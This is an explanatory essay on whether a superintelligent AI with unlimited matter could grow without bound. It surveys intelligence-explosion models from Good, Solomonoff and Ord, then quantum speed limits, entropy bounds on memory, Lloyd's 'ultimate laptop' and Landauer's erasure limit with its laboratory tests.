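# Physical limits on the growth of an artificial superintelligence with unlimited matter

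## What the question asks and the quantities it turns on

An artificial superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) require such a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

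The question is whether an artificial superintelligence that never runs out of raw material or fuel could eventually pass every finite level of intelligence and power to act. Such growth is open-ended, whether it is fast or slow. Unlimited matter would remove an obvious limit on the computers the system runs on, but they would still have to get rid of heat, and their parts would still have to exchange signals that travel no faster than light.

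### Why AI that improves AI might grow without limit

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to match a human baby, and a little more again to match the baby Newton. They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good conceded that a selfish machine might not wish to design its replacement, but it could improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

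The best-known version followed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good expected such machines to design all later machines. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design a better machine, which would design a better one still.

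This argument gives an endless series of better machines, but it doesn't establish open-ended growth because it doesn't fix the size of each improvement. If every improvement is half as large as the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never exceed a certain level. Good knew that a ceiling was possible. In the 1962 essay he thought it "odds on" that none existed, which is a judgement of the odds more than an argument. A note to the same essay suggests that a brain with too many neurons might face insuperable problems of organisation, as oversized firms and countries do. Good thought human brains had stopped growing for more ordinary reasons, such as the weight of head a person can carry. But the worry about organisation applies directly to a machine with unlimited matter, because its special advantage is that it can always become larger.

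Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, turned the explosion into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with *c* = 1 for the humans alone. Spending on AI adds machine researchers at a rate *R* times the computing power that a dollar buys. That computing power doubles every four years when *c* = 1, and proportionally faster when *c* is larger. Together these assumptions give

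*dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R*, with *A* = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173 per year.

Because of the squared term, once *c* is large, doubling the community roughly quadruples its growth rate, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years add up to 4 years. With *R* = 1, meaning that one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.51 years.

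Like most people, Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities of this sort usually show that the equations have broken down, and he identified the steady fall in computing costs as the most important assumption. He called infinity "a bit high" but still expected at least hundredfold growth in the 11 years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) identifies a more basic problem with the infinity. Improvement comes in rounds: an AI system designs a successor, which must be built before the next round starts. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If generation times can never fall below some minimum, whether a year or a microsecond, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total on that date is finite too, no matter how large the gains. To reach infinity by a given date, generation times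 must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to have a finite sum. If they do, even small and dwindling gains are enough. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and for any physical machine that seems right, since chips take time to make and signals take time to cross them. A minimum generation time rules out infinite intelligence by any given date, but it still allows open-ended growth, because a process with rounds of fixed length can pass every finite level given unlimited time.

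### Ceilings, slowing growth and exponential growth

Doubling times distinguish three possible kinds of growth. Under a finite ceiling, doublings eventually stop. Under unbounded but slowing growth, doublings continue but take longer and longer. Under sustained exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time.

Three quantities all start at 1. The one with a ceiling gains half as much at each step as at the step before. The slowing one gains 1/2 at step 2, 1/3 at step 3, and so on. The exponential one doubles at each step.

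| Step | Finite ceiling | Unbounded but slowing | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 | 512 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 | 6 × 10^29 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 | 5 × 10^300 |

The slowing quantity passes 10 at step 12,367 and needs about 1.5 × 10^43 steps to pass 100. It is still open-ended, because it eventually passes every number. Over the first three steps it runs 1, 1.5, 1.83, while the quantity with a ceiling runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, so anyone measuring roughly would take them for the same process. Ord similarly argues that no measurement over a finite period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth. A record of fast progress therefore can't settle whether a ceiling exists. An argument for a ceiling needs another basis, and physics is the natural place to look for one.

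### What "unlimited matter" can mean

The assumption of unlimited matter leaves out where the matter is and how fast it arrives, and the answer depends on both.

Suppose first that any amount of matter is available in one place. The machine can then be large and still fairly compact, but its own gravity becomes a problem as it grows. A machine ten times as wide at the same density has a thousand times the mass. The radius inside which a mass collapses into a black hole is proportional to the mass, so that radius becomes a thousand times larger while the machine's own radius becomes only ten times larger. At any fixed density, there is a size at which the two radii are equal. On this reading, adding matter eventually does more harm than good, and there is probably an upper limit on any single machine.

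If the matter is spread through space, the main problem is distance rather than collapse. Total operations per second can keep rising with the amount of matter in use, but a signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A computer the size of the galaxy would therefore behave less like one mind than like many minds exchanging messages very slowly. It also takes time to reach more matter. A frontier that moves outward at constant speed encloses a volume that grows as the cube of time, which is why Ord describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic". Under cubic growth, each doubling takes about 26 per cent longer than the one before. Once a machine growing exponentially has used up the nearby matter, its growth must slow to this pace or below, however good its designs are.

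The last possibility is that matter keeps arriving forever, but at a bounded rate. If a machine receives a thousand tonnes a year and turns all of it into computers, its size doubles between year 1 and year 2, again by year 4, and again by year 8, but the doubling from year 512 takes another 512 years. If the machine instead burns each delivery as fuel when it arrives, it stops growing and runs at constant power indefinitely. The total number of operations it has performed still rises, so whether growth continues depends on which quantity is being measured.

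### Speed, memory and total work

Physical limits apply to quantities that can be counted, such as a computer's speed, memory and total work. Speed is the number of operations per second, where an operation is one elementary change of the computer's state, such as flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Memory is the number of bits the computer can hold. Total work is the number of operations it performs over its lifetime, which depends on both its speed and how long it runs. According to the physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, energy limits speed and entropy limits memory.

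Lloyd then estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter within our cosmic horizon could have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the big bang, or on more bits if gravity can also store information. The horizon he used is the edge of the region from which information could have reached us so far. For comparison, his deliberately high estimate for all computers in use around 2001 was 10^31 operations over two years, on 10^21 bits.

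Exponential growth would quickly close even a gap this large. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. A total that starts at 10^31 and quadruples every year passes 10^120 in about 148 years.

One of these quantities can also be unlimited while another is finite. A machine of fixed speed that runs forever performs an unlimited number of operations, but if it has only ten bits of memory, it has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. If it works by fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps, and from then on it repeats itself. The same is true of a machine with 10^90 bits, though its cycle can be far longer. A machine with fixed memory can therefore run forever and still have only a finite number of different thoughts, so its knowledge can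 grow without end only if its memory does too.

### Entropy, temperature and waste heat

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If you shake a closed box of eight coins, they can land in 2^8 = 256 arrangements of heads and tails. It takes eight yes-or-no answers to identify the arrangement, so the coins have eight bits of entropy. For someone who knows that every coin is heads, the entropy is zero. Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system could be in, given what is known about it. In ordinary matter, the positions and motions of atoms play the role of the coins, and physicists usually state entropy in joules per kelvin. One bit is about 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin. The same 256 arrangements that allow the box to have eight bits of entropy also allow it to store eight bits of data.

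Temperature is the amount of energy a body takes in per unit increase in its entropy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, adding one bit of entropy takes about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. At 3 kelvin, it takes a hundredth of that. Landauer's principle, that erasing a bit must release heat, is based on this ratio.

A machine leaves the total amount of energy unchanged but reduces the part that can still do work, which is called free energy. A litre of boiling water next to a litre of ice water can drive a small engine, because the engine can tap the heat flowing from one to the other. If the two are mixed, the lukewarm water contains just as much energy but can't drive the engine, because mixing destroyed the free energy. The energy that remains is waste heat. An engine that draws heat at 600 kelvin in surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of it into work, so at least 500 of every 1,000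 joules end up warming the surroundings.

Unlimited fuel keeps the machine from running short of free energy, but it does not help remove waste heat. A computer can need energy without turning it into heat, so its energy needs alone do not determine how much waste heat it must produce. Lloyd gives the example of a quantum computer that stores a bit in the spin of an atomic nucleus. Flipping the spin takes energy in its interaction with a magnetic field, but nothing in physics requires that energy to become heat.

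### Computation, intelligence and capability

All these limits concern computation, meaning operations on bits. Intelligence is how well a system achieves goals across a wide range of tasks, an idea that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made precise in a score called universal intelligence. Capability is what the system can bring about in the world. A limit on one of these need not limit the others, though much writing about superintelligence treats them as interchangeable.

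Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) illustrates the gap between computation and intelligence with noughts and crosses. Learning programs easily find the game's perfect strategy, and a computer a billion times faster can play it a billion times faster but no better. If the world contained only this game, computation could keep growing forever without making such a program more intelligent. The real world is far richer, and how far this lesson applies to it is one of the main points in dispute. A machine with fixed hardware can also become more intelligent through better software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance has recently fallen about threefold each year.

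Greater intelligence does not remove every limit on capability. Researchers who think a thousand times faster than people still have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a factory to be built. The Google DeepMind report lists other limits, including the speed of light and problems that no program can solve, that keep a superintelligence from being all-knowing or all-powerful. Capability can also keep rising after intelligence stops increasing, because a system with a thousand times as many factories can do much more even if it is no more intelligent.

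How growth looks also depends on the measure used. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress can look linear in Elo and exponential in the basic measure. Growth without bound in the basic measure is still growth without bound in Elo, because the logarithm of an unbounded quantity is also unbounded. Other changes of scale can make a bounded quantity infinite. In Ord's example, a system's average time between failures rises to infinity when its accuracy reaches 100 per cent, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on one set of tasks.

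## How energy limits speed and entropy limits memory

A computer works by changing its physical state, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any change that a measurement could reliably detect. The more energy the computer has, the shorter that time can be. The number of different states the computer can be in limits its memory. Neither limit depends on the technology used to build the computer.

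### The least time for a change of state

When a bit flips from 0 to 1, the machine moves to a state that a measurement can tell apart from the old one with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy *E* needs at least

*t* = πħ/2*E*

to reach an orthogonal state. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds, and *E* counts only the energy above the lowest level the system can have.

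The proof is short. Any quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies, each with its own weight, and the weights add up to 1. Picture each component as an arrow of length 1 that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. In time *t*, a component with energy *E*ₙ turns through the angle *E*ₙ*t*/ħ. At the start all the arrows point the same way. The system reaches an orthogonal state when the weighted average of the arrows is zero, so that they cancel out. To find the earliest time at which this can happen, Margolus and Levitin use an inequality that holds for every angle *x* from zero upwards:

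cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*).

The cosine and sine are the horizontal and vertical parts of an arrow turned through an angle *x*. Replacing *x* with *E*ₙ*t*/ħ and averaging over the components gives an average angle of *Et*/ħ. If the arrows cancel, the average cosine and sine are both zero. The inequality then becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ, so *t* ≥ πħ/2*E*.

Some systems reach this limit exactly. One example is an equal combination of two levels with energies 0 and 2*E*, whose average energy is *E*. After a time πħ/(2*E*), the upper level's arrow has made half a turn while the lower one has not moved, so the two cancel. According to Lloyd, quantum logic gates in laboratory machines already flip bits as fast as the small energies in their interactions allow.

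A computer with energy *E* can therefore flip at most 2*E*/πħ bits per second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule. A system that runs through a long series of distinct states can go only half as fast, which is why Margolus and Levitin put the gain from an extra joule at about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. The factor of two makes little difference in what follows.

Dividing the same energy among more processors does not change the total number of operations per second. If a thousand processors share one joule, each has a thousandth of the energy and takes a thousand times as long per flip, so together they perform as many flips per second as one processor with the whole joule. Parallel machines may still suit some problems better.

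### Bremermann's earlier estimate

The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had reached a similar figure decades earlier. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that every data processor, living or artificial, has the same maximum processing rate per unit of mass. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit* gives the rate as 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram, or 2 × 10^50 per kilogram, which is within a factor of three of the modern bound.

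Bremermann's number held up better than his reasoning. He combined *E* = *mc*² with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he took to limit how accurately anyone can measure energy in a given time. Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had shown that this reading is mistaken. The principle instead limits how fast a system with a given spread of energies can change its state. Even this gives no speed limit for a system with a given average energy, because the spread can be as large as you like. Margolus and Levitin derived a limit that depends on the average energy.

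Bremermann also counted bits sent along a channel, which is different from counting changes of state. Landauer (1996), in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication*, proposed ways to send messages without a minimum energy requirement per bit.

### Memory and the number of states

A machine with *W* distinguishable states can store log₂ *W* bits of data. This is also its maximum entropy in bits, which is *S* = *k* ln *W* in joules per kelvin, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Any limit on the machine's entropy therefore limits its memory.

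The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed such a limit for any system with energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R*:

*S* ≤ 2π*kRE*/ħ*c*,

where *c* is the speed of light. In bits, this comes to about 2.6 × 10^43 for each kilogram of mass and each metre of radius. A kilogram in a one-litre sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, could hold at most 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Bekenstein arrived at this bound by thinking about black holes. If matter of a given size and energy could carry unlimited entropy, dropping it into a black hole could lower the total entropy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The formula does not contain the gravitational constant, though, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) traces the bound to quantum mechanics and special relativity alone.

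Stating the bound precisely took a long time because quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, so the entropy inside a sharp boundary has no well-defined value. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) reports that the formula fails under some straightforward definitions of entropy and energy. Horacio Casini's *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008) subtracts empty space's contribution, which allows a rigorous proof of one form of the bound. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) accepts the proof but points out that both sides of the inequality can now be negative, which makes them harder to interpret for a device that stores data.

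A related bound depends on surface area rather than energy. No region can hold more than about 10^69 bits per square metre of its surface. The limit for the one-litre sphere is about 5 × 10^67 bits, which only a black hole would reach.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the limits on speed and memory to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, the "ultimate laptop". A kilogram has an energy *mc*² of 9.0 × 10^16 joules, and putting this into the speed limit 2*E*/πħ gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

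The memory takes more work, because it depends on the greatest entropy that this much energy can have in a litre. Lloyd estimated it by supposing that all the energy takes the form of light bouncing around inside the box. The energy of such light rises with the fourth power of temperature:

*E* = π²*V*(*kT*)⁴/15ħ³*c*³,

where *V* is the volume. For 9.0 × 10^16 joules in one litre, *T* comes out at 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of the light is 4*E*/3*T*, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. At 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin for each bit, that makes 2.13 × 10^31 bits, some 75 billion times less than the Bekenstein bound allows. A fuller calculation would include other particles besides light, but it would not change much: with 10,000 times as many kinds of particle, the memory would be only ten times larger.

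Nobody knows how to build this machine, which would have to turn all its matter into energy and then control the result exactly. To an onlooker, it would look like a plasma at close to a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. But it would have to be in one precisely known state at every moment, or its memory would hold noise instead of data. Lloyd assumed that such control is possible in principle but conceded that it is far beyond current practice. Quantum computers run cold and at low energy because that makes them easier to control.

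The need to correct errors also limits speed. Correcting an error means getting rid of the information about what went wrong, which Lloyd supposed the laptop radiates from its surface as heat. Even at 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin, the surface can radiate only a limited number of bits per second, so the laptop can correct its errors only if fewer than one operation in ten billion goes wrong. At that error rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the power output of the Sun. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

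A more modest but still extreme design would not convert its matter into energy, so it would not have to contain an explosion. A kilogram of matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and took part in 10^15 operations per second, which Lloyd considers the limit for ordinary electromagnetic interactions, the total would be 10^40 operations per second.

### Can a computer get around the speed limit?

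The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how fast a system can pass through distinguishable states. It limits computing speed only if each operation takes the machine to a new distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer in which not every operation does this.

Jordan's design has a clock, a row of quantum bits (qubits) whose positions number the steps of the program. When the clock is at position 5, the data are in the state that five operations produce. A quantum system can be in a combination of many states at once, so Jordan can spread the clock over many positions, as a wave about as wide as the program is long. The wave travels along the row, starting in idle steps before the program and ending in idle steps after it, where the data contain the finished result.

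Moving such a broad wave by one position hardly changes it. It reaches a distinguishable state only after travelling roughly its own width, so it passes through about three such states during the whole run, whether the program has a thousand operations or a billion. The number of operations per second per joule therefore grows in proportion to the program's length, without limit. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the operations still happen in the right order because the uncertainties are all correlated.

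This refutes the claim that energy alone limits the speed of computation, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts the point. The design does not make unlimited speed possible, and Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely. If the forces between the qubits have a fixed strength, longer programs need less energy but run no faster. Raising the speed at a fixed energy requires forces that grow with program length. Jordan left open whether any design could have unlimited speed while both its energy and its forces stay bounded, and whether such a machine could work despite noise. The design also uses a lot of memory, because the basic version needs a clock qubit for every operation.

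Jordan suggests that space, rather than energy, may limit how fast a given piece of matter can compute. If qubits need some minimum spacing and signals have a maximum speed, two neighbours cannot interact in less time than a signal takes to pass between them. At a spacing of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, light takes 3 × 10^-19 seconds to pass from one qubit to the next. Each qubit can then take part in at most 3 × 10^18 operations per second, and a kilogram with 10^25 qubits can perform at most about 3 × 10^43 operations per second.

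*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) shows a simpler way to beat the bound, though only on a narrow task. The task is to count the 1s in a long string of bits, divide by 2,000, and give either 0 or 1,000, whichever is *not* the remainder. If the remainder is neither, both answers are correct. An ordinary computer keeps a running count and flips at least one bit for every 1. Sinitsyn's machine instead turns a single spin by a thousandth of a half-turn for every 1, which takes a thousandth as long as a full flip at the same field strength. A remainder of 0 leaves the spin where it began and a remainder of 1,000 leaves it pointing the opposite way, so one measurement at the end always gives a correct answer. The positions in between are too alike to tell apart, so the machine could not give the count itself.

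There is no complete reply to these results. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, restate the limit of 2*Et*/πħ operations in a time *t* without addressing Jordan's construction. Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, proved that the rate of a sequence of operations can rise at most in proportion to the power supplied, and only as its square root if the system that controls the operations behaves classically. A hundred times the power would give at most a hundred times the speed, or ten times with classical control. But Woods assumes that the data pass through a series of distinguishable states, so the proof doesn't cover machines that avoid them. A more promising approach is to find how much energy the operation itself requires, whatever state the machine is in. Aifer and Deffner (2022), in *From quantum speed limits to energy-efficient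 quantum gates*, derived lower bounds on this energy.

Jordan's objection matters little for open-ended growth. If it holds, the true speed limit for a kilogram may be higher than Lloyd's figure and may depend more on spacing than on energy, but neither possibility would limit the growth of a machine that can keep adding kilograms.

### Why a finite memory must repeat itself

Finite memory is a more serious obstacle to endless growth. The isolated ten-bit machine must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, and one with *N* bits must do so within 2^*N* steps.

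The ultimate laptop could run for a number of seconds about 6 × 10^30 digits long before it had to repeat itself. Over the lifetime of a star, repetition would not limit in practice what such a machine could think about.

Outside input can break the cycle, but it doesn't remove the limit on memory. A machine that receives random numbers may never repeat the same sequence, but it is still in one of its 2^*N* states at any moment and can remember at most *N* bits of everything it has received. Once its memory is full, it has to erase something to store anything new. Any external storage it writes to counts as part of its memory. An isolated quantum machine with a finite number of energy levels will also eventually return arbitrarily close to an earlier state, though not necessarily exactly to it.

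How fast the memory has to grow depends on what counts as new. A counter with 399 bits can take 10^120 steps without repeating, and each further bit doubles that number, so its memory can grow extremely slowly and still avoid repetition. But a counter only produces the next number. A machine that keeps what it learns needs room for all of it, and compression can reduce that room only up to a point. Alan Turing's theoretical model of a computer already allows for this growth because, as Reilly and Lloyd point out, its memory is finite at every moment but can be extended without limit.

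Correcting errors adds to the demand for clean bits. Reilly and Lloyd show that if each operation fails with a small probability ε, correction uses up about ε log₂(1/ε) clean bits per operation. A machine that performs 10^20 operations per second and makes one error in every 10^15 needs about five million clean bits each second. It can take them from new memory or clear old ones by expelling the noise as heat. Either way, at any fixed error rate above zero, the number of clean bits needed grows in proportion to the number of operations.

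### What more matter changes

All these limits apply to a given amount of matter or a given region of space. A tonne of matter in a cubic metre has the same density as the ultimate laptop and a thousand times its limits, 5.4 × 10^53 operations per second and 2.1 × 10^34 bits. The formulas set no maximum energy or radius, so with unlimited matter they don't rule out any level of speed or memory.

Memory needs space as well as mass. A thousand times the energy in the same litre would give the laptop a thousand times the speed but only about 180 times the memory. The surface-area bound is stricter because it holds no matter how much energy a region contains. A region ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the maximum memory. A machine inside a fixed boundary therefore has a finite memory however much matter is added, and it can keep having new thoughts forever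 only if it keeps expanding.

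## Why erasing information produces heat

A machine whose memory can't grow fast enough has to erase old bits to make room for new ones. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer at temperature *T* must give off heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, answered in 1961 that it must whenever it erases information. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, a minimum now called the Landauer limit.

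### Landauer's argument

A bit in a real computer consists of many atoms, so each of its logical states, 0 or 1, covers a huge number of microscopic arrangements. Under the laws of physics, each arrangement of an isolated system evolves into exactly one later arrangement, and no two evolve into the same one. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (Frank, 2019) derives the limit from this fact.

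Suppose a memory has 10 arrangements that count as 0 and 10 that count as 1, and its surroundings can be in any of 100 arrangements. If the bit could have either value, there are 20 × 100 = 2,000 possible arrangements of the whole. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was. Since no two arrangements can merge, the 2,000 starting arrangements must lead to 2,000 different final ones. But the memory now has only 10 arrangements available, so the surroundings must have at least 200. Their number of arrangements has at least doubled, so their entropy has risen by at least one bit, or *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain that much entropy by absorbing *kT* ln 2 of heat.

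At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, and at 3 kelvin it is a hundredth of that. A machine that erases 10^20 bits per second must give off at least 0.29 watts at 300 kelvin, or 2.9 milliwatts at 3 kelvin. Cooling the machine only helps if the heat can leave at the lower temperature. If the machine runs at 3 kelvin inside a room at 300 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator needs about 0.28 watts to pump out the 2.9 milliwatts, so the room still receives 0.29 watts.

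Frank adds that erasure does not always increase the total entropy. If a bit contains only random noise, resetting it moves one bit of entropy from the memory to the surroundings, and a slow enough process could move it back. But most bits in a computer depend on other bits. Suppose one bit is random and a second bit is a copy of it. Together they have one bit of entropy, because anyone who knows the first also knows the second. If the computer resets the second bit without using the first, the surroundings gain a bit of entropy while the first bit keeps its own, so the total rises from one bit to two. The random motion of the surroundings soon destroys any trace of the link between the two bits, which makes the increase permanent. If the computer instead uses the first bit to turn the second back to 0, it loses no information and need not produce any heat.

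### Operations with no minimum heat

Landauer's argument applies only when different starting states end up as the same state. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always determines its input. Copying a bit into a blank memory cell is also one-to-one, because the pair 0,0 stays as it is and the pair 1,0 becomes 1,1. Neither operation has to produce a minimum amount of heat.

An AND gate, by contrast, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the gate erases its inputs, there is no way to tell which of the other three input pairs produced an output of 0. With all four input pairs equally likely, the inputs have 2 bits of entropy and the output has 0.81, so the gate loses 1.19 bits and must give off at least 1.19 *kT* ln 2 of heat. A gate that keeps its inputs avoids this loss. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in steps that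 lose no information.

Experiments support the distinction. In one that Frank describes, Orlov and colleagues (2012) moved electric charge through a resistor and found that the transfer could produce much less heat than *kT* ln 2 when it did not erase known information.

### Maxwell's demon

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones, making one side of a box hot and the other cold. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, although the second law of thermodynamics forbids turning heat from uniformly warm surroundings into work.

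Leo Szilard simplified the puzzle in 1929 to a box containing one molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle, checks which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half. The molecule does *kT* ln 2 of work as its space doubles, using heat from the surroundings. The box is then in its original state, and the demon can repeat the cycle.

Szilard, and later Léon Brillouin, thought that observing the molecule must use at least as much energy as the demon gains. Bennett argued in 1982 that observation need not use this energy, because recording "left" or "right" in a blank memory is a form of copying. But each cycle fills another bit, so a demon with a finite memory must eventually erase its records. Erasing each bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work, which cancels the work the demon gained.

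The demon therefore uses up blank memory as it turns heat into work. With 10^20 blank bits at 300 kelvin, it could convert up to 0.29 joules before its memory was full.

### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the limit directly until 2012, partly because the heat involved is so small. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes that first experiment in full. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switching between two spots 10,000 times a second created two neighbouring traps. The bead represented 0 when it was in the left trap and 1 when it was in the right.

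At high laser power, the barrier between the traps was more than 8 *kT*, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance. To erase the bit, the experimenters first lowered the barrier to 2.2 *kT*. They then moved the water past the bead at a steadily increasing speed, so that the drag pushed the bead into the left trap wherever it had started, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the force and the bead's recorded path, and repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

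The average heat fell as they pushed the bead more slowly, taking from 5 to 40 seconds. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.72 *kT*, close to the predicted 0.69 *kT*, with an uncertainty of about 0.15 *kT* on each measurement. The bead ended in the correct trap at most about 95 per cent of the time, so the group averaged only the successful runs to estimate the heat of a perfect erasure.

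Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer achieved complete erasure and added a control in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). They photographed a 200-nanometre particle every 10 milliseconds. A computer calculated the force that a pair of traps would exert at the particle's position, and electrodes applied that force. This let them choose the shape of the traps freely and set a barrier of 13 *kT* between the traps, high enough to prevent accidental crossings.

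In the erasure runs, the experimenters lowered the barrier, tilted the traps towards one side and raised the barrier again. In the control runs they did the same without the tilt, so the particle was equally likely to end on either side and the number of possible states did not fall. The average work, extrapolated to infinitely slow operation, was 0.71 ± 0.03 *kT* in the erasure runs and 0.05 ± 0.03 *kT* in the control runs. Moving the barrier up and down therefore took almost no work by itself, which is strong evidence that the work in the erasure runs went into reducing two possible states to one.

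The limit applies to the average over many runs. In both experiments, some individual runs released less heat than the limit, and a few took heat from the water, because chance collisions with water molecules sometimes help push the particle the right way.

The limit also held in quantum experiments with magnetic molecules, atomic nuclei and superconducting circuits, which Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) review in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*. It held in another experiment where the memory was a pair of energy levels in a single trapped calcium ion and the ion's vibration served as the surroundings.

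For a quantum memory and its surroundings, David Reeb and Michael Wolf turned the limit into an exact equation:

*Q*/*kT* = Δ*S* + *I* + *D*.

Here *Q* is the heat released and Δ*S* is the entropy that the memory loses, with one bit counted as ln 2. *I* measures the correlation left between the memory and its surroundings, and *D* measures how far the process has pushed the surroundings out of equilibrium. Neither can be negative, so the heat can't fall below *kT*Δ*S*. In 2025 a group that included Jens Eisert extended the tests to many interacting quantum particles, using a gas of ultracold atoms to track how contributions like *I* and *D* changed over time. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (2026) concludes that the lower limit on heat is the same for quantum and classical bits, but that the amount of heat released differs.

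Reeb and Wolf's equation assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and uncorrelated with the memory. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report several theoretical cases in which dropping these assumptions lets the heat fall below *kT* ln 2. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) also describes an apparent violation of this limit, using an unusual thermal bath. Erasure in such cases still uses up free energy, which surroundings out of equilibrium supply.

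### Why fast erasure costs more

The limit of *kT* ln 2 applies to infinitely slow erasure. Pushing a bead through water takes a force proportional to its speed, so moving it the same distance in half the time doubles the work lost to friction. For slow operation, the average cost of erasing a bit in time *τ* is therefore about

*kT*(ln 2 + *B*/*τ*),

where *B* depends on the device. Bérut and colleagues measured a *B* of 8.15 seconds. A five-second push thus cost about 2.3 *kT* and a forty-second push would cost about 0.9 *kT*. For Jun and colleagues, *B* was about 21 seconds, so coming within 10 per cent of the limit would have taken about five minutes per bit.

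Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a memory made from a tiny vibrating beam that came close to the limit in about 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 seconds for earlier devices. If erasure is even faster, heat can't leave the beam in time, so the beam warms up and erasing takes more energy again. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) describes the transition from slow erasure, during which the memory stays at the temperature of its surroundings, to erasure so fast that hardly any heat escapes before it ends.

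More matter can reduce the extra heat produced by erasing bits quickly. Ten times as many memory cells, each working ten times more slowly, erase the same number of bits per second with a tenth of the extra heat. But however many cells a machine has, erasing each bit still produces at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. A machine's error rate can be brought as close to zero as desired, but according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, eliminating errors completely would take unlimited time, energy or complexity of control.

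### John Norton's objection

The philosopher John Norton has argued for more than two decades that the usual case for Landauer's principle is unsound. One of his objections, made with John Earman, is that this case is circular. If the principle follows from the second law, it can't be used to defend that law against Maxwell's demon, and if it doesn't, it needs some other proof.

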